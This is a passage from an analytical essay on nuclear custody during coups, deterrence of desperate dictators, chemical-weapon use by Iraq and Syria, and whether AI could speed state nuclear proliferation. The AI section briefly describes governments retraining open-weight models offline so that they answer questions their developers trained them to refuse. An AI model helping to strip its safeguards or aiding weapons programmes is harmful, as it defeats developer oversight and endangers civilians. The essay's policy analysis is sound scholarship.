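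Procedures for checking that a nuclear order is genuine depend on everyone agreeing who may give it, and a coup or civil war can end that agreement. If the army splits, two commanders may each claim the authority, and the guards at a storage site have to choose between them. The government could take the weapons apart or move them to safer places, but this would leave it less able to respond to a foreign enemy who took advantage of the turmoil. Fighting near a storage site might also set off a weapon or scatter plutonium. Political turmoil can also lead officials to take risks they would normally avoid. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He thought a public success would help protect the weapons programme from radicals.

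Waltz's question about whom a faction would aim at applies only to deliberate use. A faction might seize a weapon to bargain with or to keep it from the other side, and an accident doesn't require a target. The better reply is that a government can store the weapons of a small arsenal in separate parts. South Africa's apartheid government stored each of its six bombs in two parts in separate vaults, and the order to assemble one had to pass through two chains of command. Arceneaux and Feaver think domestic unrest helps to explain these precautions. Sagan himself would like the United States and Russia to copy small nuclear states that keep their warheads apart from their missiles.

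South Africa could do this because it faced no major outside threat. The custody argument is strongest for a government that has enemies both at home and abroad. Missing warheads, or guards who received contradictory orders, would be direct evidence for it. If the same custodians stayed in charge and could account for every weapon throughout a coup, that would count against it. But this would be weak evidence if the army had stayed united, because the guards would never have had to choose whose orders to follow.

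### A ruler who expects to fall

The threat of retaliation deters a ruler less when he already expects to lose his life and his country, as Waltz admitted about Hitler's situation in 1945.

The effect can be large. A 1 percent chance of retaliation should normally deter the ruler in the earlier example, who has a hundred times as much to lose from retaliation as to gain from an attack (L = 100G). But if he thinks there is a probability *q* that he will die whatever he does, retaliation can only take away his remaining chance of survival, so the break-even chance of retaliation becomes G/(G + (1 − *q*)L). That is about 9 percent if *q* is 90 percent, and 50 percent if *q* is 99 percent.

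The formula assumes the ruler cares only about himself. A ruler who hopes his children or his movement will survive him still has something to lose. He also needs something to gain from using the weapons, such as frightening off an invader or taking revenge. He would have targets in a foreign invasion, but in a revolt in his own capital he could hit few targets without also killing his supporters.

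American policy shows how hard it is to deter such a ruler. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned North Korea that any nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would end the Kim regime. The warning gives Kim a reason for restraint only while he believes restraint will let him survive. If he thinks an invading army has come to overthrow him anyway, the warning gives him little reason to hold back. Sagan therefore suggests offering his commanders "golden parachutes", promises that those who disobey an order to use nuclear weapons will not be held responsible for their leader's aggression.

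They build on Waltz's reply that subordinates stop obeying a ruler who is clearly finished. The promise works only if officers hear it, believe it and expect to live long enough to benefit. The promise would be useless if an automated system could launch the weapons without them.

No personalist ruler has yet lost power by force while he had nuclear weapons, so this argument is untested. The closest comparison is with rulers who had chemical weapons. The argument would look much stronger if a cornered ruler got his nuclear weapons ready, and weaker if he left usable ones alone to the end. If they went unused because his officers refused to fire, Waltz's explanation would be right. Of the four arguments, this one depends most on the kind of government, because losing an election gives nobody a reason to start a nuclear war. The threat of foreign conquest, however, could put an elected leader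 in a similar position.

### Limited attacks between nuclear states

Nuclear weapons may also encourage smaller attacks. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this effect, known as the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. If two enemies can destroy each other, neither wants an all-out war. Each knows this about the other, so each may conclude that it can get away with a raid, a land grab or support for militants because the victim will not dare to respond too strongly.

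Waltz largely accepted this. The National Interest quotes his view that in a nuclear world "only limited wars can be fought", and he thought the trade-off worthwhile. It is worthwhile if those wars stay limited. But a small war gives officers a reason to move warheads out of storage and a nervous ruler a reason to believe a false alarm, so the paradox increases the other dangers.

India and Pakistan are the usual example. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized high ground on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them out without sending its army across the line. In 2019 India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory, which Narang and Sagan describe as the first time one nuclear power had used air power against another in this way. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. Both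 later clashes went beyond what India was willing to do in 1999, but neither came close to the full-scale war of 1971.

This fits the paradox, although the two countries had fought over Kashmir long before they had nuclear weapons and might have kept fighting without them. Statistical studies have reached different results. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight wars but more likely to have lesser conflicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used different methods in 2015 and found no significant effect on either. A clear rise in small attacks after two rivals acquired nuclear weapons, with their dispute otherwise unchanged, would be better evidence than either study.

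The paradox does not depend on dictatorship. India was a democracy throughout these clashes, and Pakistan had an elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, when its troops crossed the line in 1999. How much the army had told him about the operation is still disputed.

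## What dictatorships, coups and chemical attacks show

Waltz expected soldiers to guard nuclear weapons carefully even when their government was in trouble, while Sagan expected mistakes and divided loyalties. Several nuclear states have been through coups or worse, so their history offers some test of both views. No dictator has used a nuclear weapon, but the governments of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Bashar al-Assad in Syria both used chemical weapons many times. Their choice of victims is the nearest thing to evidence about whom a nuclear-armed dictator might attack.

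### Four arsenals in political crises

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) is the best collection of cases. In it, specialists describe what happened to nuclear weapons during upheavals in France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel and South Africa, so four of the ten have had a serious crisis of this kind.

In April 1961 France was a democracy with no usable nuclear arsenal yet, but it had a nuclear device at Reggan, a test site in the Algerian Sahara. Generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers on the night of 21 April. Their leader, Maurice Challe, asked the general in charge of the tests, Jean Thiry, not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us". President Charles de Gaulle wanted the test as soon as possible. Thiry hesitated for about a day. The commander of French forces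 in the Sahara had joined the coup, and some of the armoured troops at the base sympathised with it. To move the device, the base sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy while an engineer carried the vital part in his Citroën. The device exploded at dawn on 25 April, a few hours after the coup collapsed.

Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the French chapter, thinks the rebels never came close to having a bomb. They had not planned to take the site and could hardly have used a test device as a weapon. He thinks de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show who was in charge. His evidence contradicts both the earlier writers who treated the episode as a narrow escape from nuclear terrorism and those who dismissed it as a myth. On that evidence, the device's fate depended for a day on one officer who had not made up his mind. His hesitation would have been far more dangerous if the base had held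 finished weapons.

China's crisis lasted longer. In September 1966, early in the Cultural Revolution, engineers at the main nuclear weapons plant in Qinghai province split into rival factions. That October, China flew a missile with a live nuclear warhead, which looked to some people like an unauthorised launch. The following January, a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Marshal Nie Rongzhen had the attempt stopped. In February, the military commander of Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals Mao had encouraged. That month, troops killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building from Red Guards in Qinghai. Prime minister Zhou Enlai then put the province under martial law, and the army took over the weapons plant.

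The Xinjiang commander could bargain with Mao by threatening to take the site, without needing a nuclear explosion. The crisis started at the top of an authoritarian government that had looked secure, so a government's outward stability is not a very reliable guide to how safe its arsenal will be in ten years.

China kept its warheads with a separate organisation, away from the troops who operated the missiles. By 1969 it had begun moving the central store to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, far from the plant. Mark Stokes, who wrote the Chinese chapter, thinks the turmoil encouraged this preference for central control, although fear of a Soviet attack may also explain the move. Central storage makes it harder for a regional commander to take the weapons. But an enemy has to hit fewer places to destroy them, and warheads have to travel by road and rail, where they are most exposed to theft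 or accident. Chinese leaders mostly prioritised the "never" side of the always/never problem.

### The Soviet collapse

In January 1990 nationalists in Soviet Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, heard from a participant that a crowd had blocked a runway as bombers prepared to fly the weapons out, and that one crew fired its cannon into the concrete to drive people away. In *Beyond Crises*, the closing chapter of the same collection, Bunn calls this an "alarming spectacle". Few details are available, and the main witness is anonymous. Alarm over the incident led Moscow to withdraw its shorter-range nuclear weapons from almost all the outlying republics before the Soviet Union broke up.

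On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials began a coup to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing away central power, and isolated him at his holiday house in Crimea. The KGB, the state security service, cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase from which a Soviet president could authorise a nuclear launch. Officers took the briefcase to Moscow the next day, and Gorbachev was without it for about three days. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff, who had the other two briefcases, both supported the coup.

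Accounts differ on how much control the plotters gained. Sokov thinks they could use the remaining briefcases and raised the alert level of nuclear forces for several hours on 19 August. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk said that aircraft there were loaded with nuclear weapons for the first time he could remember. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) writes instead that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases. According to his sources, the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force also agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces.

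These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, the elected or appointed civilians had little control. Tsypkin cites a senior Soviet official who said that the general staff could retaliate without the president's approval. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* quotes the prosecutor who investigated the plot, who concluded that army generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces. The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this in September and came away unconvinced, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

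The commanders who refused to help the junta lend Waltz some support, because they acted cautiously when they could not tell who would win. But they had good reasons to doubt the plotters, whose nominal leader, Gennady Yanaev, appeared on television with shaking hands. A more convincing usurper might have met less resistance. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that no country has safeguards against a top leadership that becomes desperate.

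The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 also forced officers to choose which country they served. In May 1992 the staff of two nuclear storage units in Ukraine swore allegiance to the Ukrainian government. This gave Ukraine physical custody of some weapons, but not the codes to arm them. Ukraine had declared that it would be a non-nuclear state, yet Sokov shows that its officials seriously considered keeping the weapons, and that military experts talked them out of it because of the cost and technical difficulty. Ukraine eventually gave the weapons up through negotiation, without any fighting over them, and the last ones left for Russia in 1996. This was an important success for custody, although it happened while Russia and Ukraine were at peace and both wanted good relations with the United States.

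### Pakistan's army and its new chain of command

Pakistan's army has controlled the nuclear arsenal while repeatedly removing civilian governments, so it continued to guard the weapons after its 1999 coup. After the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died in 1988, however, the new president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, kept the programme's secret files himself rather than give them to the prime minister. He handed them to the army when he had to leave office in 1993. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who wrote the chapter on Pakistan for Sokolski and Tertrais, argues that political crises endangered the weapons less than many outsiders believed.

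Pakistan has a fairly good record of protecting its warheads but a poor record of protecting its nuclear secrets. Its worst known failure happened without a coup, when a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in the enrichment programme, copied three warhead designs and supplied at least one to Libya. Militants have also attacked bases that outsiders suspect of housing nuclear work, though there is no public evidence that they obtained a weapon.

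The fighting with India in May 2025 put Pakistan's nuclear arsenal under external pressure. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called militant camps, some of them in Pakistan's heartland province of Punjab. By 10 May India was hitting air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. That day Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees nuclear decisions, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire within hours.

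The ceasefire fits Waltz's view that such wars stay limited. But Indian missiles had landed close to people who would help run a nuclear war, and Pakistani commanders had to judge quickly what the strikes were for. An attack on an air base can look like the start of an attempt to disarm a country. No public evidence shows that either side prepared nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot say how close either came, because neither government publishes its alert status.

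Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, became a field marshal ten days after the fighting, according to Al Jazeera's *Will Pakistan's defence overhaul strengthen or upset its military balance?* (2025). That November, parliament passed a constitutional amendment that also made the army chief the chief of defence forces, above the heads of the navy and air force. The new post includes full command of the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The president approved Munir's appointment as chief of defence forces on 4 December, The Wire's *Field Marshal Asim Munir is Now Pakistan's First Chief of Defence Forces* reports.

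The amendment also created a commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces. Only an army officer can hold the job. The commander reports through the army's own chain of command, according to *Pakistan Army*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The prime minister filled the post in July 2026, according to the Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). The same amendment gives Munir lifelong immunity from prosecution. By August, *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan* (Pramanick, 2026) described a command structure that also gives him significant power over military personnel.

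Having the army, navy and air force all answer to one officer makes guards less likely to receive contradictory orders. The prime minister's control was already weak. Tertrais wrote in 2013 that few people doubted the military would have the final say on nuclear use. But officers who owe their careers to one man may be reluctant to tell him he is wrong, as McDermott warned about personalist rulers. Pakistan is not yet a personalist regime in that sense, since the army remains a strong institution with its own procedures. The country's record of guarding its nuclear weapons comes from an army that has never split, so it is a poor guide to what the guards would do if rival generals fought to succeed Munir.

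### Whom Iraq and Syria attacked with chemical weapons

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and by 1982 the Iranians had pushed its army back across the border. From 1983 Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iranian troops, and later against Iraqi Kurds. The attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. Iran had no chemical arsenal to retaliate with for most of the war, and the Kurds never had one.

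Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical weapons in war, in 1931, but it used them against Iran in the 1980s. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iranians in 1984 and identified Iraq as the attacker in 1986, but other governments did little to punish it. The United States even restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984. A ruler deciding whether to attack people who cannot retaliate has to guess how other governments will respond, and in the 1980s Saddam Hussein had little reason to expect serious punishment.

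But Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel and a similar number at Saudi Arabia and its neighbours, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical ones. Before the war, the American secretary of state, James Baker, had given Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, a letter from President George H. W. Bush threatening the strongest response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Aziz later told a United Nations inspector that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat. It was partly a bluff, since Bush had already decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons, according to Baker's memoirs.

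This is one of the better pieces of evidence for Waltz. Saddam was badly advised and had started two disastrous wars, yet he didn't use his worst weapons against enemies who could destroy him. He may also have held back because coalition soldiers had protective equipment, because air attacks made it hard for Iraq to organise chemical strikes, or because the coalition stopped before it reached Baghdad, so he was never fighting for his life against it. Bush's letter had also warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil installations, but Iraqi troops still set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam also fired missiles at Israel, which had nuclear weapons, so fear of a nuclear reply at most stopped him from using chemical ones.

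A few days after the ceasefire, Saddam faced a revolt in southern Iraq and came closer to losing power than he had during the war. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that his forces used nerve agent against rebels around Karbala during the revolt. Within about a week, he had gone from withholding chemical weapons against an enemy who could retaliate to using them on his own people. The earlier objection that a ruler facing revolt has few useful targets did not hold for chemical weapons, but it is stronger for nuclear weapons, which would destroy the city he was trying to keep.

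Syria followed much the same pattern. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to more than 1,400. United Nations inspectors confirmed the sarin attack but had no mandate to identify the attacker. Under threat of American air strikes, Assad joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

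A joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons, blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. It also blamed them for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. After Russia vetoed the joint team's renewal, the OPCW set up its own investigation team, which attributed further attacks in 2017 and 2018 to the Syrian air force, including one that killed 43 people in Douma. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. Investigators also blamed the Islamic State group for several attacks with mustard agent.

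Assad used chemical weapons on people in areas held by rebels, who had no comparable weapons. Israel bombed Syria many times during the war, but he never used chemical weapons against it, or against American or Turkish forces. The United States punished him for chemical attacks by firing cruise missiles at an air base in 2017 and striking again with Britain and France in 2018, but neither attack threatened his rule.

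### From chemical weapons to nuclear ones

Both rulers acted as though they cared far more about retaliation than about the ban on chemical weapons. That supports Waltz's claim about dictators who face a strong enemy, but it doesn't suggest that a non-nuclear country with no nuclear ally, or a rebellious province, would be safe. Tannenwald's nuclear taboo might still protect them, but only if a ruler who ignored the long-standing chemical weapons ban would respect the taboo, or at least fear the governments that do.

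Saddam and Assad may have chosen victims who could not retaliate partly because such people often lack masks and shelter too, and chemical weapons work best against the unprotected. Masks would make little difference to a nuclear explosion, so this part of the pattern might not apply to nuclear weapons. A chemical attack is also easier to deny and to keep small. Both governments killed with chemicals for years while friendly governments disputed the evidence, but no ruler could expect other governments to treat the nuclear destruction of a city as uncertain. The foreign response would probably be much harsher, so nuclear use against a defenceless enemy should be rarer than chemical use.

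The chemical record also offers a test of the argument about rulers who expect to fall. Muammar Qaddafi still had mustard agent when rebels overthrew him in 2011 but didn't use it. Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 without a known chemical attack in his last days, although inspectors had never been able to confirm that he had given up all his chemical weapons. Saddam, however, did use nerve agent in March 1991. These cases suggest that desperation doesn't reliably lead to use, perhaps because a ruler may have somewhere to flee or his forces may collapse too fast. The test is only partial, because none of the three had a weapon that could destroy an invading army or an enemy capital.

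### What the statistics can show

Way and Weeks (2013), in *Making It Personal*, argued that personalist dictators are much more likely than other dictators to seek nuclear weapons. Most earlier statistical work had compared democracies with dictatorships as a whole and found that they behave alike. A personalist ruler can ignore objections to the cost, and a nuclear programme gives him military power that depends on scientists rather than on soldiers who might overthrow him.

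In a 2012 draft covering 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks scored regimes on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces, and compared how often each kind of government pursued nuclear weapons. They used two sets of dates because scholars disagree about when some programmes began. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years in power by one set of dates and 7 percent by the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 percent for all other governments.

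Personalist regimes often mismanage their programmes, so they might spend more years trying simply because they take longer to finish. The draft therefore also looks only at when governments start. In the simplest version of this analysis, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another government to begin a programme in a given year. But there were only 17 starts in one set of dates and 15 in the other, and the result was of borderline statistical significance. This is good evidence that personalist rulers try more often, although most never tried and the size of the effect is uncertain.

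In a 2009 study, Michael Horowitz found that new nuclear states were more prone to militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between governments, and that the difference faded as they gained experience. This supports the worry that the first years are dangerous. However, fewer than a dozen countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and several of them were already in bitter conflicts, which may be why they wanted the weapons.

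Bell and Miller's disagreement with Rauchhaus about pairs of nuclear states shows how fragile such results can be. Rauchhaus compared pairs of countries, year by year, over more than a century. His estimates implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. A number that large suggests a problem with the model, because if a group has no wars in the data, a standard model can always fit slightly better by moving that group's estimated risk closer to zero. Bell and Miller used methods better suited to rare events, and the apparent effect disappeared.

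They did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side had nuclear weapons, and thought this was because countries widen their ambitions after getting the bomb. They found no effect between two nuclear states, but there may still be one. The fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 killed roughly a thousand soldiers, which is enough by the usual definition to count as a war between nuclear states. The data are too thin to settle the matter, because one such case can change the result.

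### What eighty years without nuclear use allow us to infer

*How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) stresses that the world has been through many crises and gained many new nuclear states since 1945 without nuclear use. This record rules out very high estimates of the danger, but the earlier example of nine states showed that it is consistent with moderate ones. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes how scholars can look at the same record and disagree about whether escalation in a crisis is a remote possibility or a plausible one.

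The record leaves room for disagreement about how likely a country is to use its nuclear weapons, as a rough calculation shows. Countries have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 530 years. If the chance of use were 0.6 percent in each of those years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no use at all. A common rule of thumb therefore treats 0.6 percent a year for each country as the highest risk the record allows.

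| Years without nuclear use in war | Number of years | Highest yearly risk the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear states since 1945 | about 530 | 0.6% |
| Stalin, Mao, Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un | about 36 | 8% |
| Stalin and Kim Jong Un only | about 19 | 15% |

A yearly risk of 0.6 percent per country would mean about a 40 percent chance of at least one use among nine countries over ten years. The true risk may be far lower, which would also fit the record of no use. For personalist rulers, the record is consistent with almost any view of the risk. Adding Mao, whom Way and Weeks treat as personalist, and Kim Jong Il to the two rulers Sagan counts still leaves an upper limit of 8 percent a year. Many scholars also class Vladimir Putin's Russia as personalist, and counting his years in power would lower the limit to about 5 percent. The longer record of all nuclear states doesn't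 help much, because Britain's decades of restraint, for example, are poor evidence about North Korea.

The cases still show that political crises can affect nuclear arsenals in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that custodians have so far kept control of the weapons. Dictators can restrain themselves when they face an enemy who can destroy them, but two of them repeatedly used banned weapons on people who posed no such threat. Personalist rulers also seem more likely to want the bomb. There is much less evidence about the situations on which Waltz and his critics disagree most. Rival parts of an army have never fought each other for control of nuclear weapons. Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the clearest case of a nuclear-armed personalist ruler attacking a country with neither a bomb nor an ally bound to defend it. Putin has not used a nuclear weapon there, and neither has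 Kim Jong Un, who sent troops to fight on Russia's side. But Ukraine has had arms and money from nuclear-armed governments that might have responded to a nuclear attack, so the war doesn't show what such a ruler would do to a country without powerful supporters.

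## The view that AI will bring such weapons within reach of more regimes

Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states failed partly because few governments wanted the bomb and partly because it is hard to build. Some analysts now expect AI to make building one easier. Building weapons of mass destruction has traditionally required materials and equipment, specialised facilities and human expertise, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. An AI model can directly supply only the expertise, so the case for alarm depends on how many governments are held back by a lack of it.

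### Replacing scarce specialists

Allison and Herzog (2025) make this case most fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They argue that large language models may soon replace the skilled staff a government has needed to design a bomb and hide the work. A model trained on scientific papers, technical manuals and simulation data could guide less experienced people through unfamiliar tasks, and a small team could finish design work that used to require a large one. In their worst case, the leading systems rival an entire weapons design team within a few years.

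Allison and Herzog's boldest claim is that AI could automatically pass on much of the tacit knowledge involved, the skill that people learn by practice and by working with others. Earlier programmes gained it slowly, by hiring foreigners or learning from their own mistakes.

They also expect AI to be more useful when combined with other technologies. Computer simulation can replace some experiments, including tests that outsiders might notice. 3D printing might let a government make parts that it would otherwise have to order from abroad, where a supplier or customs officer could become suspicious.

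AI could help with weapons work even if no one builds it for that purpose. A specialised program for a nuclear task gets written only if a customer wants it, but AI companies improve their general models at mathematics, coding and science because those skills sell in every industry. A model meant for spreadsheets or drug discovery therefore picks up some of the skills that weapon design needs. As a small example of this general usefulness, Allison and Herzog had an OpenAI model check the derivations and debug the code for their own article, and then reviewed its output themselves.

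The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that earlier technologies were specialised hardware, whereas commercial AI is so widespread that most countries already have people who use it well. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations. The comparison supports their point about how quickly people can adopt a cheap civilian tool, but nuclear engineers may wait months to learn that a process is failing, far longer than the minutes it takes a drone pilot to find out whether an attack has worked.

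The argument from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group in Washington, starts with fissile material instead of weapon design. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), written for the group, draws on interviews with 32 specialists and lists increased proliferation among three main risks from commercial innovation. Enrichment has already become cheaper, less energy-intensive and harder to detect. Fuelling one large power reactor for a year takes many times the enrichment work that one weapon needs, so a plant for a small arsenal can be much smaller than a commercial one. Several interviewees feared that AI and advanced manufacturing together would make such a plant easier to build in secret. AI could explain obscure techniques, identify dead ends early and help plan the research.

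The same interviewees stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinion without a consensus, and they don't estimate how likely any of this is.

They add that easier enrichment would make the material in a bomb harder to trace. Waltz expected Iran not to arm terrorists partly because a weapon might be traced back to it. If more governments could enrich uranium secretly, investigators would have more possible sources to rule out after an explosion, and a government that passed on a weapon would have less reason to fear being identified.

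### Why a government gains more than a terrorist group

Much of the public work on AI and these weapons is about individuals and small groups. Herzog, Berke and colleagues report in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that several leading AI companies have restricted their models because they could not rule out helping novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, examined whether AI could help malicious actors acquire nuclear material or sabotage nuclear facilities. Its preliminary finding is that AI may speed up existing threats to nuclear infrastructure more than it creates new ones. AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, and VCDNP (2025) suggests this may be because progress towards a bomb seems to require deep expertise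 and secret information.

Terrorist groups are less of a concern here because they have no way to make fissile material, however good the advice they get. A government may already have uranium ore, a research reactor, several hundred engineers and the power to keep visitors away from a site, so expertise can be the main thing it lacks.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a project needs both the material and the expertise to succeed, and AI raises the chance of getting the expertise from 20 to 80 percent.

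| Invented case | Chance of getting material | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Government with its own plants | 80% | 16% | 64% |

The chance of success quadruples in both cases, but it rises by less than one percentage point for the group and by 48 points for the government. A finding that AI gives terrorists little practical help with nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence about how much it would help governments.

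A government's staff are also better able to use the help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who divides people into novices, sub-experts and experts. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical training in the right discipline but has never worked on a weapon. A country with a civilian nuclear industry may have many such people. They can ask a model good questions and notice some of its mistakes, which a novice often cannot do, and they have more left to learn than an expert.

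Israel killed senior Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, on the theory that their knowledge would be hard to replace. If an AI model could help younger colleagues take over their work, such killings would delay a nuclear programme less.

It is less clear how many governments are in this position. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel and have not built weapons. More expertise would change little for these states, because they have chosen not to build them. A government with no nuclear industry needs far more than advice. The argument applies best to governments in between, which have some facilities and trained people but whose programmes run slowly or badly. That small group could include personalist regimes that start programmes and then mismanage them.

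AI would help governments less with chemical weapons. Iraq and Syria both produced nerve agents without it, and most states with a chemical industry could probably do the same. Biological weapons depend more on skill, so AI might help a government more with them, although the government would still have to make and handle the agent safely.

### Models that no developer supervises

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and alert the authorities. A secret weapons programme has good reason to avoid such a service, because its questions would reveal what it was working on and where it was stuck. Companies can also withhold a model. Herzog and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

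A developer loses these powers when it publishes an open-weight model. A government can download the parameters and run the model on computers with no internet connection, so nobody outside sees the questions. It can train the model further on experimental records that it would never send to a foreign company, and to answer questions that the developer trained it to refuse. It keeps its copy even if it is later sanctioned. The government still needs powerful chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training a new one. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed ones, which is a short delay for a weapons programme expected to last ten years.

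Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. They name the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses. Its members decide by consensus, and they include Russia but not China. Export controls also cannot recall a model that people have already copied around the world, so any effective rule would have to apply before publication and would need Chinese cooperation.

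In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a wider programme for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from what they call rogue actors. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They borrow the idea of nonproliferation from nuclear policy. Governments would track advanced AI chips, help protect model weights from theft and require safeguards in the models. They regard the public release of a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction as irreversible, and possibly worse than theft by a rival superpower, which would have reasons to keep the model to itself.

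By rogue actors they mostly mean terrorists, and mention rogue regimes only in passing. Their examples are AI hackers and virologists rather than bomb builders. Some of their measures would work less well against a government. Checking customers may stop a lone extremist from using a closed model, but a state can set up front companies or use an open model. Controlling chips is more promising, since a large computing centre is harder to buy and hide than a model file. But a weapons programme may need only a modest number of chips, and governments under sanctions have long experience of smuggling.

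### Easy nukes and a cheaper route to fissile material

So far the argument has been that AI helps people do things some governments already know how to do. A more speculative version is that AI could find an easier way to do them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In his story Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, also discovers that anyone can set one off with some glass, a metal object and a battery. He cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and before long any inventive science student can work out the method. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but many cities would still be destroyed, some by people who only want to see what would happen.

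The danger of giving individuals access to such weapons comes from how many people there are. If eight billion people could each build a bomb and one in ten million wanted to use it, there would be 800 attackers. There are fewer than 200 governments, so the same proportion would give practically none, and rulers risk losing their countries to retaliation. How many more governments would build or use a bomb if it became easier depends on their motives.

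Bostrom also considers milder cases. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, he thinks most cities might survive. That might not meet his definition of a devastated civilization, which requires the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or an economic collapse on a similar scale. The definition would be met if the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release. The important case for unstable regimes is milder still. Fissile material would become cheap enough for a poor government but remain out of reach for five people. Having a few more nuclear states would fall well short of Bostrom's threshold, but those states could still destroy several cities.

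Some of the people Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that AI might discover additional routes to enriched uranium. Allison and Herzog point to research in which large models produced new mathematical proofs, reaction mechanisms and shortcuts in algorithms, so it is no longer fair to reply that language models can only rearrange what people already know.

Engineers cannot test enrichment plants the way a computer checks a mathematical proof, or the way chemists try many reactions in a laboratory and discard the failures. They would have to build the equipment, find out whether it survived months of use, and then scale it up. Each failure would cost money and might attract attention.

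Laser enrichment shows how long this can take. American government scientists began developing one laser method in the early 1970s. The company that took it over gave up in 1999 without building a commercial plant.

There may also be no cheap way to separate uranium isotopes. The two main isotopes are almost identical chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent, and well-funded scientists have been looking for easier ways to separate them since the 1940s. AI's recent discoveries make it unwise to assume that no model could find a cheap method, but they are not evidence that one exists.

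### Which steps are shown and which are extrapolated

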